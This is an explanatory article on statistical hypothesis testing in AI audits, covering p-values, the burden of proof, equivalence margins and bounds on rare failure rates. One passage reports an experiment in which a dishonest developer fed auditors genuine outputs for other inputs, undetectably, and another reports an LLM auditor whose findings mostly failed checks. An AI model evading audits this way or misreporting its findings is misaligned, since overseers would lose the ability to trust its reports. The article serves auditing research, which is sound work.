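# Hypothesis tests in AI audits: judging claims about AI system behaviour from samples

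## What does it mean to test a claim about an AI system statistically?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria fixed in advance. Auditors check whether a hiring tool treats groups of applicants alike, whether a chatbot meets an industry standard, or whether a developer's accuracy figure is right. Many of these questions depend on how often a system does something, but auditors can't observe its response to every input users will ever give it. They observe a sample of responses and draw conclusions about the rest, knowing that another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. Hypothesis testing is the part of statistics that deals with this uncertainty. Before looking at the data, the auditor decides which results will count against a claim and calculates how often that rule will lead to a wrong verdict.

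### Who audits, and what they can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. Internal auditors belong to that organisation. External auditors are independent but work for it under contract. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no such contract. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) instead counts all independent outsiders as external, and notes that the public tends not to regard internal audits as credible.

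An audit is also supposed to do more than measure a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit can include both, but a qualified party carries it out systematically, from evidence, so that other people can rely on the conclusion. Much of the work called auditing doesn't meet this standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI system integration, found that most had no external, independent auditor.

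The arithmetic of a test is the same whoever does it, but testers' access to the system varies a great deal. Internal teams may be able to see the model's inner workings and training pipeline. Outside researchers, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), often have only black-box access, which means they can choose inputs and record outputs but can't see what happens in between. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without being allowed to take it apart.

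That is often enough for measuring a rate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained a second set of neural networks to estimate, from limited information, how far each classifier's average prediction differed between two groups. Raising the number of queries, within a range of 4 to 100, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating network was reasonably large. Giving the estimating network access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

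In their second experiment, a dishonest developer answered queries with the model's genuine responses to other inputs. An auditor who saw only the final predictions could not tell these replies from honest ones at better than chance, however many queries the budget allowed. Cen and Alur had listed faithfulness to real behaviour among the advantages of black-box audits, while also naming manipulation as an open problem. The later result suggests that this advantage depends on the developer answering honestly. Queries also do not reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

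Querying a model is also a good way to find possible flaws, but an auditor still needs a procedure for deciding which of them to believe. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke, and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit each one three times through queries alone. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But across all its audits, including those of unflawed models, it reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of these reports failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but was too small to pass the threshold. In 15% of all the checkable reports, the program could not find what was described.

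### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service assistant that "handles billing questions reliably". No observation could contradict this. To get a claim that data can count against, the auditor has to pin down five things:

- The system: one version of the model, with its instructions and settings, on stated dates. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour changes.
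- The population of inputs: say, every billing question that customers typed in October. A failure rate always belongs to some population, and the same assistant would have a different rate on the hardest tenth of those questions.
- The criterion for failure: the answer gives an amount, date or rule that contradicts the company's own price list.
- The tolerance: the assistant may fail on at most 5% of the population.
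- The sampling method: a random-number generator picks 200 questions from the October log, each question having the same chance, and the assistant answers each one once.

Cen and Alur put this in general form. Here *f* is the system and *g*(*f*) is the amount by which it oversteps a requirement; the system complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For the billing assistant, *g*(*f*) = *p* − 0.05, where the failure rate *p* is the share of the population on which the assistant fails. The auditor can't observe *p* directly and has only 200 marked answers.

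People often leave these details out, and statisticians have complained about it. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) notes that people sometimes make performance claims about live facial recognition without giving any information on sampling or confidence intervals, and warns that a single accuracy figure can mislead without a measure of uncertainty.

### Two sources of chance

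The first source of chance variation is the draw of inputs. Even a random draw of 200 questions may contain a larger share of hard ones than the full October log. The second is the system itself. Generative AI works by sampling from a probability distribution, as Dobriban (2025) stresses in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one five minutes later.

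Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that the assistant fails on question *x*. Then for one answer to one randomly drawn question:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var[θ(*x*)] + E[θ(*x*)(1 − θ(*x*))]

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right comes from questions differing in difficulty, and the second comes from the assistant's inconsistency on a given question.

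Suppose assistant A always fails on 5% of the questions and never on the others, while assistant B has a 5% chance of failing on any question. If the auditor draws 200 questions at random and takes one answer to each, A and B are statistically indistinguishable, and the observed failure rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of 1.5 percentage points for both. If the auditor instead draws 20 questions and asks each one ten times, there are still 200 answers, and the standard error for B is still 1.5 points. For A it rises to 4.9 points, because A gives the same result every time a question is repeated, so the auditor has only 20 independent observations.

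Where real systems fall between A and B has to be measured. Wang compared pairs of language models on the same questions and found that the models' own inconsistency usually added more noise than the choice of questions, so collecting repeated answers was useful. Repeated answers don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were sampled, however. Whether that uncertainty matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on one fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. A claim about October's billing questions in general concerns the second kind of accuracy, which is more uncertain. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly across all similar questions.

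### Sixteen failures in 200

The auditor runs the 200 questions and counts 16 failures, a rate of 8%. The vendor claimed at most 5%. The claim may be wrong, or the sample may have produced an unusually high number of failures by chance.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the auditor presumes true unless the data make it implausible. Here it is the vendor's claim, *p* ≤ 0.05. (Presuming the opposite is also possible, and shifts the burden of proof.) If the true rate is exactly 5%, and the marking is correct, the number of failures *X* follows a binomial distribution:

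P(*X* = *k*) = C(200, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(200 − *k*)

C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 200 questions fail. The expected number of failures is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Adding up the probabilities for *k* = 16 to 200 gives 0.044. This is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. The calculation uses a failure rate of exactly 5% because that is the upper limit of the claim, and any lower rate would make 16 or more failures less likely.

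Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value assumes the whole statistical model, of which the null hypothesis is only one part. If somebody picked the 200 questions because they were awkward, the p-value might be small for that reason alone, and nobody could tell this from the p-value itself.

The auditor rejects the claim if the p-value is at or below the significance level, a cut-off chosen before the data come in. The usual cut-off is 5%, or 0.05. With 200 questions, this means rejecting the claim at 16 or more failures, since 15 would give a p-value of 0.078. The auditor saw 16 failures, just enough to reject the claim.

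The rule can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the significance level caps its probability. A Type II error is failing to reject a false one. Statisticians call a test calibrated when its actual error rate matches the stated one. This test's Type I error rate is slightly below the stated one because failures come in whole numbers. It is 4.4% when the true failure rate is 5%.

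Calibration can be much worse than that. Suppose the auditor tests assistant A, whose true failure rate is exactly 5%, by asking 20 questions ten times each, and keeps the 16-failure rule. Two bad questions are now enough to produce 20 failures, and at least two turn up in 26% of such audits. The test's false-positive rate is therefore 26%, although the auditor would report it as 5%.

Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a departure of a stated size exists. If the assistant's true failure rate is 8%, the chance of seeing at least 16 failures in 200 is 54%. The Type II error rate is the remaining 46%, so an assistant that fails at more than 1.5 times the rate the vendor promised would pass nearly half of such audits. At a true rate of 10%, the power rises to 86%. Because power varies with the true rate, it has to be reported with the departure it assumes.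 Power describes the design before data collection, and Greenland and colleagues advise against using it to interpret a result afterwards.

A confidence interval is more useful for that. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For a 95% interval, the exact binomial method includes every failure rate at which a count as high as the one observed, or higher, has at least a 2.5% chance, and so does a count as low or lower. For 16 failures in 200, the 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 12.7%.

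The interval includes the 5% tolerance even though the test rejected the claim, because the test is one-sided and the interval is two-sided. The test checks only for rates above the tolerance, so it rejects the claim when the p-value is below 0.05. The interval splits its 5% error rate between the two sides, so it would exclude the tolerance only if that p-value were below 0.025, and here it is 0.044. A one-sided 95% lower limit, which matches the test, is 5.1%, just above the tolerance. The evidence is narrowly against the claim, and the true rate could plausibly be slightly over the tolerance or more than double it. Reporting only "rejected" would leave out both the narrow margin and the range of plausible rates.

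### Two common misreadings

The p-value of 0.044 is the probability of seeing 16 or more failures in 200 questions if the vendor's claim is true. Because the calculation assumes that the claim is true, it cannot give the probability that it is. That probability also depends on how common true claims are. Suppose 1,000 vendors each claim a failure rate of 5%, and the true rate is 5% for 900 of their assistants and 8% for the other 100. If an auditor asks each assistant 200 questions, about 18.5 of the 5% assistants and 10.3 of the 8% assistants are expected to fail exactly 16 times. Each of these audits has a p-value of 0.044, and the claim is true in 64% of them. If the two kinds of assistant were equally common, the claim would be true in only 17% of the audits with 16 failures, although the p-value would still be 0.044.

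Even people trained in statistics often misread significant results. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of these studies, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives the probability that it is true.

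The other misreading is to treat a result that misses the cut-off as confirmation of the claim. Suppose the auditor had counted 15 failures. The p-value of 0.078 would not be significant, but the 95% interval would run from 4.3% to 12.1%, so the data would also fit a failure rate of twice the tolerance. The auditor could conclude only that this sample was not enough to reject the claim. With a small sample, a false claim can easily pass. With 20 questions, the test needs 4 failures to reject, so an assistant with a true failure rate of 8% passes 93% of the time. Cen and Alur explain that significance works only for rejecting a null hypothesis, and that no amount of data yields a statistically significant confirmation of one.

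People are less likely to mistake a non-significant result for "no effect" when they see a confidence interval. Lytsy and colleagues describe research on Australian students in which 39% made this mistake when they saw the result as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval.

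## Who has to prove the case, the auditor or the provider?

A sample often doesn't settle a claim, and the verdict then goes to whichever side the auditor presumed to be right. The choice of null hypothesis can therefore decide an audit. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a court choosing a presumption, which the opposing party then needs evidence to overturn.

### An audit as a decision rule

Their general form for a requirement, *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, covers much more than the billing assistant's failure rate. If no answer to any input in a set *S* may be more toxic than a limit η, then

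*g*(*f*) = max over *x* in *S* of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) − η

where ℓ is the toxicity score of the answer to input *x*. If a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups may differ by at most η, then

*g*(*f*) = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 2]| − η

To judge compliance, the auditor needs evidence (here, 200 marked answers) and a decision rule that turns it into one of two verdicts. The auditor caps the false-positive rate, then chooses the rule within that cap that most often rejects a false null hypothesis. Cen and Alur call this cap the "tolerance" of the audit. It is the significance level, which is separate from the 5% failure rate that the vendor's claim allows.

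The last part is a statistical model, the set of assumptions that connect the system to the evidence, such as that the 200 questions are a random draw from October's log. Without these assumptions, the error rates are undefined. Cen and Alur also use the statistical model to decide how much access an auditor should get, which is enough to justify the assumptions. Being able to query the system and knowing the distribution of inputs may be enough for a requirement about rates, but an audit of whether an AI model has really "unlearned" some of its training data may need more access.

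The auditor can then set up the test in either direction:

- Presumption of compliance: *H*₀: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 against *H*₁: *g*(*f*) > 0
- Presumption of non-compliance: *J*₀: *g*(*f*) > 0 against *J*₁: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0

If the auditor presumes compliance, the system passes unless there is strong evidence against it, so the burden of proof is on the auditor. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the burden is on the provider. The 5% cap limits the chance of failing a compliant system in the first case and of passing a non-compliant one in the second.

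### Eight failures in 200

Suppose the assistant fails on 8 of the 200 questions. That is 4%, below the 5% tolerance, so most people would probably say it had passed.

An auditor who presumes compliance calculates how often an assistant with a true failure rate of 5%, exactly at the tolerance, would fail 8 times or more. This would happen 79% of the time, so the result is no evidence against the claim, and the assistant passes. An auditor who presumes non-compliance calculates how often the same assistant would fail 8 times or fewer. This would happen 33% of the time. An assistant that is slightly too unreliable would therefore get a result this good about one time in three, so the auditor can't reject non-compliance, and the assistant fails.

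To reject non-compliance at the 5% level, the auditor needs a failure count so low that an assistant with a true failure rate of 5%, the tolerance, would do that well at most 5% of the time. Such an assistant has a 6.2% chance of 5 failures or fewer, which is too high, and a 2.6% chance of 4 or fewer. The provider therefore needs 4 failures or fewer, an observed rate of at most 2%, to prove that its true rate is no more than 5%.

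| Failures in 200 | Auditor presumes compliance | Auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Passes | Passes |
| 5 to 15 | Passes | Fails |
| 16 or more | Fails | Fails |

The middle row covers a wide range of results. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 5% lands in it 93% of the time. For 8 failures, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2.0% to 7.1%, and the tolerance is well inside it. A 90% interval matches running both tests at the 5% level. "Fails" in the middle row means only that the provider has not proved its case. It does not settle what the auditor should do about an inconclusive result.

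### What each presumption rewards

A provider that is presumed compliant has little reason to help the auditor. The less data it hands over, the more often a bad system passes, and with no data the system always passes. An honest provider gains almost nothing from a larger sample, because its system passes at least 95% of the time whatever the sample size. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which covers bias audits of hiring tools but does not specify the null hypothesis.

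A presumption of non-compliance reverses the incentive, giving a provider that believes in its product a reason to supply more data. With 20 questions, even a perfect score is not enough to pass, since an assistant with a 5% failure rate gets one 36% of the time. An assistant with a true failure rate of 4% has about a 10% chance of passing with 200 questions and a 66% chance with 2,000. The provider also has a reason to build a product that is clearly better than required, since an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 95% chance of passing with 200 questions.

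When the provider has to prove the case, providers that keep their promises by a modest margin can still fail the audit. An assistant with a true rate of 3% does what the provider claimed, but fails 72% of audits with 200 questions. A large company can more easily pay for a few thousand more marked answers than a small one can.

A provider benefits from supplying data that make its system look good, and those data may not be representative. The presumption of non-compliance therefore works as intended only if the auditor chooses the sample or it is drawn at random.

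Proving compliance is harder still when the requirement covers every kind of input, as the toxicity limit does, because one confirmed violation refutes compliance and no list of good answers can rule one out. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing two null hypotheses side by side. The "model's null" is that the system meets a minimum score in every subgroup above a certain size. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search strategy will eventually find a subgroup where the system falls below that score. Rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit.

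These two hypotheses are opposites only if the search strategy would find any weak subgroup given enough time. In simulations with a weakness planted in chemistry questions, auditors who fixed their sampling plan beforehand often missed it and passed the system. Their arithmetic was correct, but the pass was little evidence that the system was robust. Shifting the burden of proof to the provider does not help much if the search is likely to miss weaknesses.

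### Proving that a difference is small

Providers also claim that a new version is as good as the old one, or that a system treats two groups alike. No finite sample can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so the auditor needs a margin δ below which a difference doesn't matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the standard form, where Δ is the true difference:

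*H*₀: |Δ| ≥ δ against *H*₁: |Δ| < δ

An equivalence test applies a presumption of non-compliance to a difference Δ. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against Δ ≤ −δ and one against Δ ≥ δ, and concludes equivalence only if both reject. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. A non-inferiority test uses only one side, because it only has to rule out that the new system is materially worse.

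Medicine has used these tests for decades. In a placebo-controlled trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug works no better than the placebo, so the company bears the burden of proof. When a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment exists, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, lets a company compare its drug *T* with the existing treatment *C*. The null hypothesis is then *C* − *T* ≥ *M*, meaning that the new drug is worse by the margin *M* or more. To reject it, the company has to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for *C* − *T* is below *M*.

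Researchers have applied the same design to AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sorted scans into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped radiologists detect cancers. The trial used a margin of 20% for its main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

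The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The p-value of 0.41 they published comes from a test of the null hypothesis that the rates are equal, so it is not evidence of non-inferiority. A test against the 20% margin gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. With a 15% margin, the same data would not have shown non-inferiority.

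In equivalence and non-inferiority tests, unlike tests for a difference, sloppy work favours the company making the claim. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect real differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. The same would happen in an AI audit if the questions were so easy that both versions of the system answered all of them correctly. Drug researchers can guard against this by adding a placebo group where that is ethical. An auditor could add a deliberately degraded version of the system and check that it scores worse on the questions.

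AI developers often claim that two models perform equally well without first stating how large a difference they would accept. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which takes less memory to run, performs as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. In Singh's experiment, two versions of the same model, compressed by different methods, scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 maths questions. But 9.12% of the answers were right only under the first method and 8.54% only under the second, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the total scores.

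They still add noise, which determines how many questions the auditor needs. For an 80% chance of proving equivalence at the 5% level when the true difference is zero, Singh uses

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × *d*) / *m*²

where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right and *m* is the margin. With *d* = 0.1766 and a margin of 2 points, *n* is 2,730, nearly three times the number in the experiment. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement, and any true difference raises it further.

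### Who should set the margin?

With a wide enough margin, almost anything counts as equivalent, so the provider can't be left to choose the margin alone. The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the existing treatment, estimated from past trials, and a drug that is worse by less than M1 still has some effect. M2 is smaller, and reflects a clinical judgement about how much of that effect patients can acceptably lose. In an example from the EMA draft, past trials put the existing drug's advantage over placebo between 10 and 16 points. A margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10 = 60% of that advantage if the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the past ones.

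EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called the judgement behind M2 subjective in comments on the FDA's draft guidance and asked the agency to accept M1 as sufficient proof that a drug works. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA did not provide a new definition in the final version. M2 does involve a value judgement, but so does any statement about how much worse a new drug can acceptably be. Without M2, a trial would answer only the easier question of whether the drug has any effect at all.

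Under EMA's draft, companies also should not choose an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size could meet it. If no feasible trial could meet a proper margin, they should admit that they can't prove the claim. They also may not justify a wider margin by pointing to advantages they merely expect, such as fewer side effects. The planners of the mammography trial, which was not a drug trial, seem to have taken a different view. Its registry entry, Veeva's *Mammography screening with artificial intelligence*, attributes the 20% criterion to "the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload". A hospital might find that trade-off reasonable, but statistics can't determine how many missed cancers are acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time.

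AI researchers have tried to set margins from data instead. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator, and sets the margin as a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the variation among human annotators. This makes the test most lenient where the humans are least consistent, and somebody still has to choose the fraction.

Calculating the margin from the test result doesn't work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have satisfied, but explicitly does not claim equivalence on that basis. For one comparison with 33 observations, that margin was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper reports the result as inconclusive. In an audit, it is sensible for a regulator or customer to set the margin before testing, after hearing from the people the system's failures would harm.

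### Where the legal parallel fails

The choice of null hypothesis determines who has to produce evidence, but not how convincing that evidence must be in the sense that courts use. Civil courts commonly ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and criminal courts whether it is beyond reasonable doubt. Both standards concern the probability of the fact given the evidence. A significance test doesn't provide that probability, so rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level doesn't mean it is 95% likely to be false.

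A significance test and a court's standard of proof can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier example of 1,000 vendors, 16 failures in 200 were enough to reject a claim. But 64% of the claims with that result were true, so a civil court that knew those figures would find for the vendor.

In many civil cases, a judge may also count withheld evidence against the party that withheld it. A hypothesis test uses only the data the auditor receives, so a provider that is presumed compliant can benefit from withholding data. An auditor could still presume compliance and remove much of this benefit by failing any provider that refuses to supply a sample of a stated size.

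Cen and Alur also concede that a test of an overall rate doesn't show whether the system treated a particular person wrongly, why it did so, or how to fix it, so it may do little to help someone with a grievance. Another limit they concede is that their framework covers one requirement at a time, and error rates change when an auditor tests several. Suppose a system sits exactly at the limit on 20 independent requirements, and the auditor presumes compliance and tests each at an exact 5% level. The system then has a 64% chance of failing at least one test.

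If the provider instead has to prove compliance with all 20 requirements, the chance of wrongly passing a system that breaks any of them stays at or below 5% without a correction. But a good system with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 12% chance of passing them all.

### Calculating the probability of compliance

Bayesian statistics can give a court the answer it wants, which is the probability of compliance. The auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what is known about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test data. A convenient prior for failure rates is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which carries about as much weight as *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier successes. After *x* failures in *n* questions, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). The probability of compliance is the share of this distribution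 at or below a failure rate of 5%.

A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, 8 failures in 200 give a 68% probability that the assistant complies. That would satisfy "more likely than not" but fall far short of "beyond reasonable doubt". The probability is also more informative than two tests that both fail to reject their null hypotheses.

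Critics usually object that the answer depends on the prior, and each side will want a different one. A sceptical auditor might argue that similar assistants fail about 10% of the time and propose Beta(10, 90). The vendor might cite its internal tests and propose Beta(2, 98).

| Prior | Probability of compliance before testing | After 8 failures in 200 | After 80 failures in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
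| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 5% | 68% | 98% |
| Sceptical auditor's, Beta(10, 90) | 3% | 24% | 94% |
| Vendor's, Beta(2, 98) | 96% | 93% | 99% |

The objection is serious with 200 questions, because the probability of compliance ranges from 24% to 93% depending on the prior. The flat prior is not neutral either. It gives a 5% chance of compliance before any testing, because rates up to 5% make up a twentieth of the range. Choosing a prior therefore raises the same dispute over the burden of proof. A regulator could fix the prior and the required probability in advance, or the auditor could report results for several priors. A larger sample helps more than either. With 2,000 questions and the same 4% failure rate, even the sceptic's prior gives a 94% probability that the assistant complies.

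## How many trials does a claim about rare failures need?

A few thousand marked answers can often settle a claim with a 5% tolerance, but some companies claim far lower failure rates. Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company that later settled with the Texas attorney general, advertised fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000. Suppose the vendor of the billing assistant makes the same claim, and the auditor again marks 2,000 answers. If the claim is true, the auditor will almost certainly see no failures. But if the true rate is ten times higher, the auditor still has an 82% chance of seeing none.

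### What a clean record proves

If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.15%, or 150 times the claimed rate. To bring it down to the claimed 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 clean answers. One person marking an answer a minute would take 5,000 hours to mark them.

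The 3 applies to 95% confidence, and becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small medical trials. The chemotherapy drug cisplatin damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, because at a 31% rate the chance of that result would be 0.69^7, or about 7%.

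The result is an upper limit, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety guidance uses 3/*n* to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. The opposite mistake is to report the rate as zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate". One example is an evaluation that found no misgrading by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 935.

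### When failures do occur

The exact limit for one or more failures follows the same logic. After *k* failures in *n* trials, it is the value of *p* at which *k* failures or fewer would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing over *i* = 0 to *k*

This is the Clopper-Pearson limit, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents that learn by trial and error, uses it to plan tests for a 5% tolerance at 90% confidence. The tester needs 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails, or 105 if two fail. At 95% confidence, these numbers rise to 59, 93 and 124.

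The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p* as failures become rarer. The table gives this number at 95% confidence. Its last two columns show how often a system that performs as claimed would still fail the test. These rates are calculated for the 0.001% tolerance and barely change for the other two tolerances.

| Failures allowed | Trials for 1% | Trials for 0.1% | Trials for 0.001% (nearest thousand) | Fails if true rate is half the tolerance | Fails if true rate is a tenth of the tolerance |
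|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 300,000 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 474,000 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 630,000 | 61% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,959 | 1,696,000 | 23% | under 0.1% |

The shortest test, which allows no failures, often rejects systems that meet the vendor's claim. A system with half the claimed failure rate is expected to fail 1.5 times in 300,000 trials, so it has only about a 22% chance of passing. Allowing ten failures raises that chance to 77% but requires nearly 1.7 million trials.

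The auditor also has to choose the row before testing. Suppose an auditor plans for no failures in 300,000 trials but, if one occurs, continues to 474,000 to try to pass the system under the second row. A system with a failure rate exactly at the tolerance would then pass 7.6% of audits instead of 5%.

Refuting the claim can take far fewer trials than supporting it. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 questions, so an auditor who presumes the claim is true can reject it after a single confirmed failure. The test has little power, though, because the auditor would usually see no failures even if the true rate were ten times the claimed rate.

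A clean record is also poor evidence that a safety improvement worked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record shifts the odds between a harm rate and half that rate. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and it gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. This multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% probability. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean record cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than half if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

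### Why a 99.9% score can mean hundreds of failures

A score of 99.9% allows 1,000 failures per million queries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.9441% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking on the company's internal safety tests, or 559 violations per million. "Five nines", or 99.999%, would allow only 10. These figures apply to real use only if users' queries resemble the test prompts. The real number may be much lower if most users ask harmless questions, or higher if many are trying to misuse the model.

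Rounding can hide failures too. A failure rate printed as "0.0%" could be anywhere from zero to just under 500 failures per million trials (0.05%), and readers can't tell where in that range it falls unless the developer also publishes the counts.

A test that takes one answer to each prompt can also miss prompts that only occasionally produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

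### Sampling where failures are likely

Auditors can reduce the number of trials if they know something about where failures occur. Suppose refund questions are 1% of the assistant's queries but cause 90% of its failures, and the overall rate is exactly 1 in 100,000. In stratified sampling, the auditor samples refund questions and other questions separately, then weights each group's failure rate by *W*, its share of all queries:

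estimated rate = Σ *W*_*h* × (failure rate in group *h*)

The estimate is right on average no matter how the auditor divides the trials between the groups. It is most precise when each group's sample is proportional to its share of queries times the standard deviation of its results, a rule called Neyman allocation. Here, the rule assigns 23% of the trials to refund questions, and the auditor gets the same precision with about a sixth as many trials.

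Real savings may be smaller. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, grouped ordinary benchmark questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied in meaning, and needed 22.9% fewer expert labels on average. Auditors usually don't know each group's standard deviation in advance. They can estimate it from a small pilot, but when failures are as rare as 1 in 100,000, the pilot will usually contain none. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that a noisy pilot can make the allocation worse than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead keeps updating the allocation as results come in, and continues to sample groups whose variability is uncertain.

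Stratification doesn't reduce the 300,000 trials in the first row of the table. If no group shows a failure, the worst case is that all the failures are in the group with the fewest trials relative to its share of queries. The upper limit is then the largest value of 3*W*_*h*/*n*_*h*, where *W*_*h* is a group's share of queries and *n*_*h* is its number of trials. The limit is smallest, at 3/*n* again, when each group's share of the trials matches its share of queries. Using 23% of the trials for refund questions would raise the limit by 29%.

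Importance sampling can give every input its own chance of selection. The auditor draws inputs from a distribution *Q* that favours likely failures, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by *P*/*Q*, where *P* is the input's probability in real use:

estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

Here, *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as *Q* gives every failing input a nonzero probability, but individual estimates can be far off.

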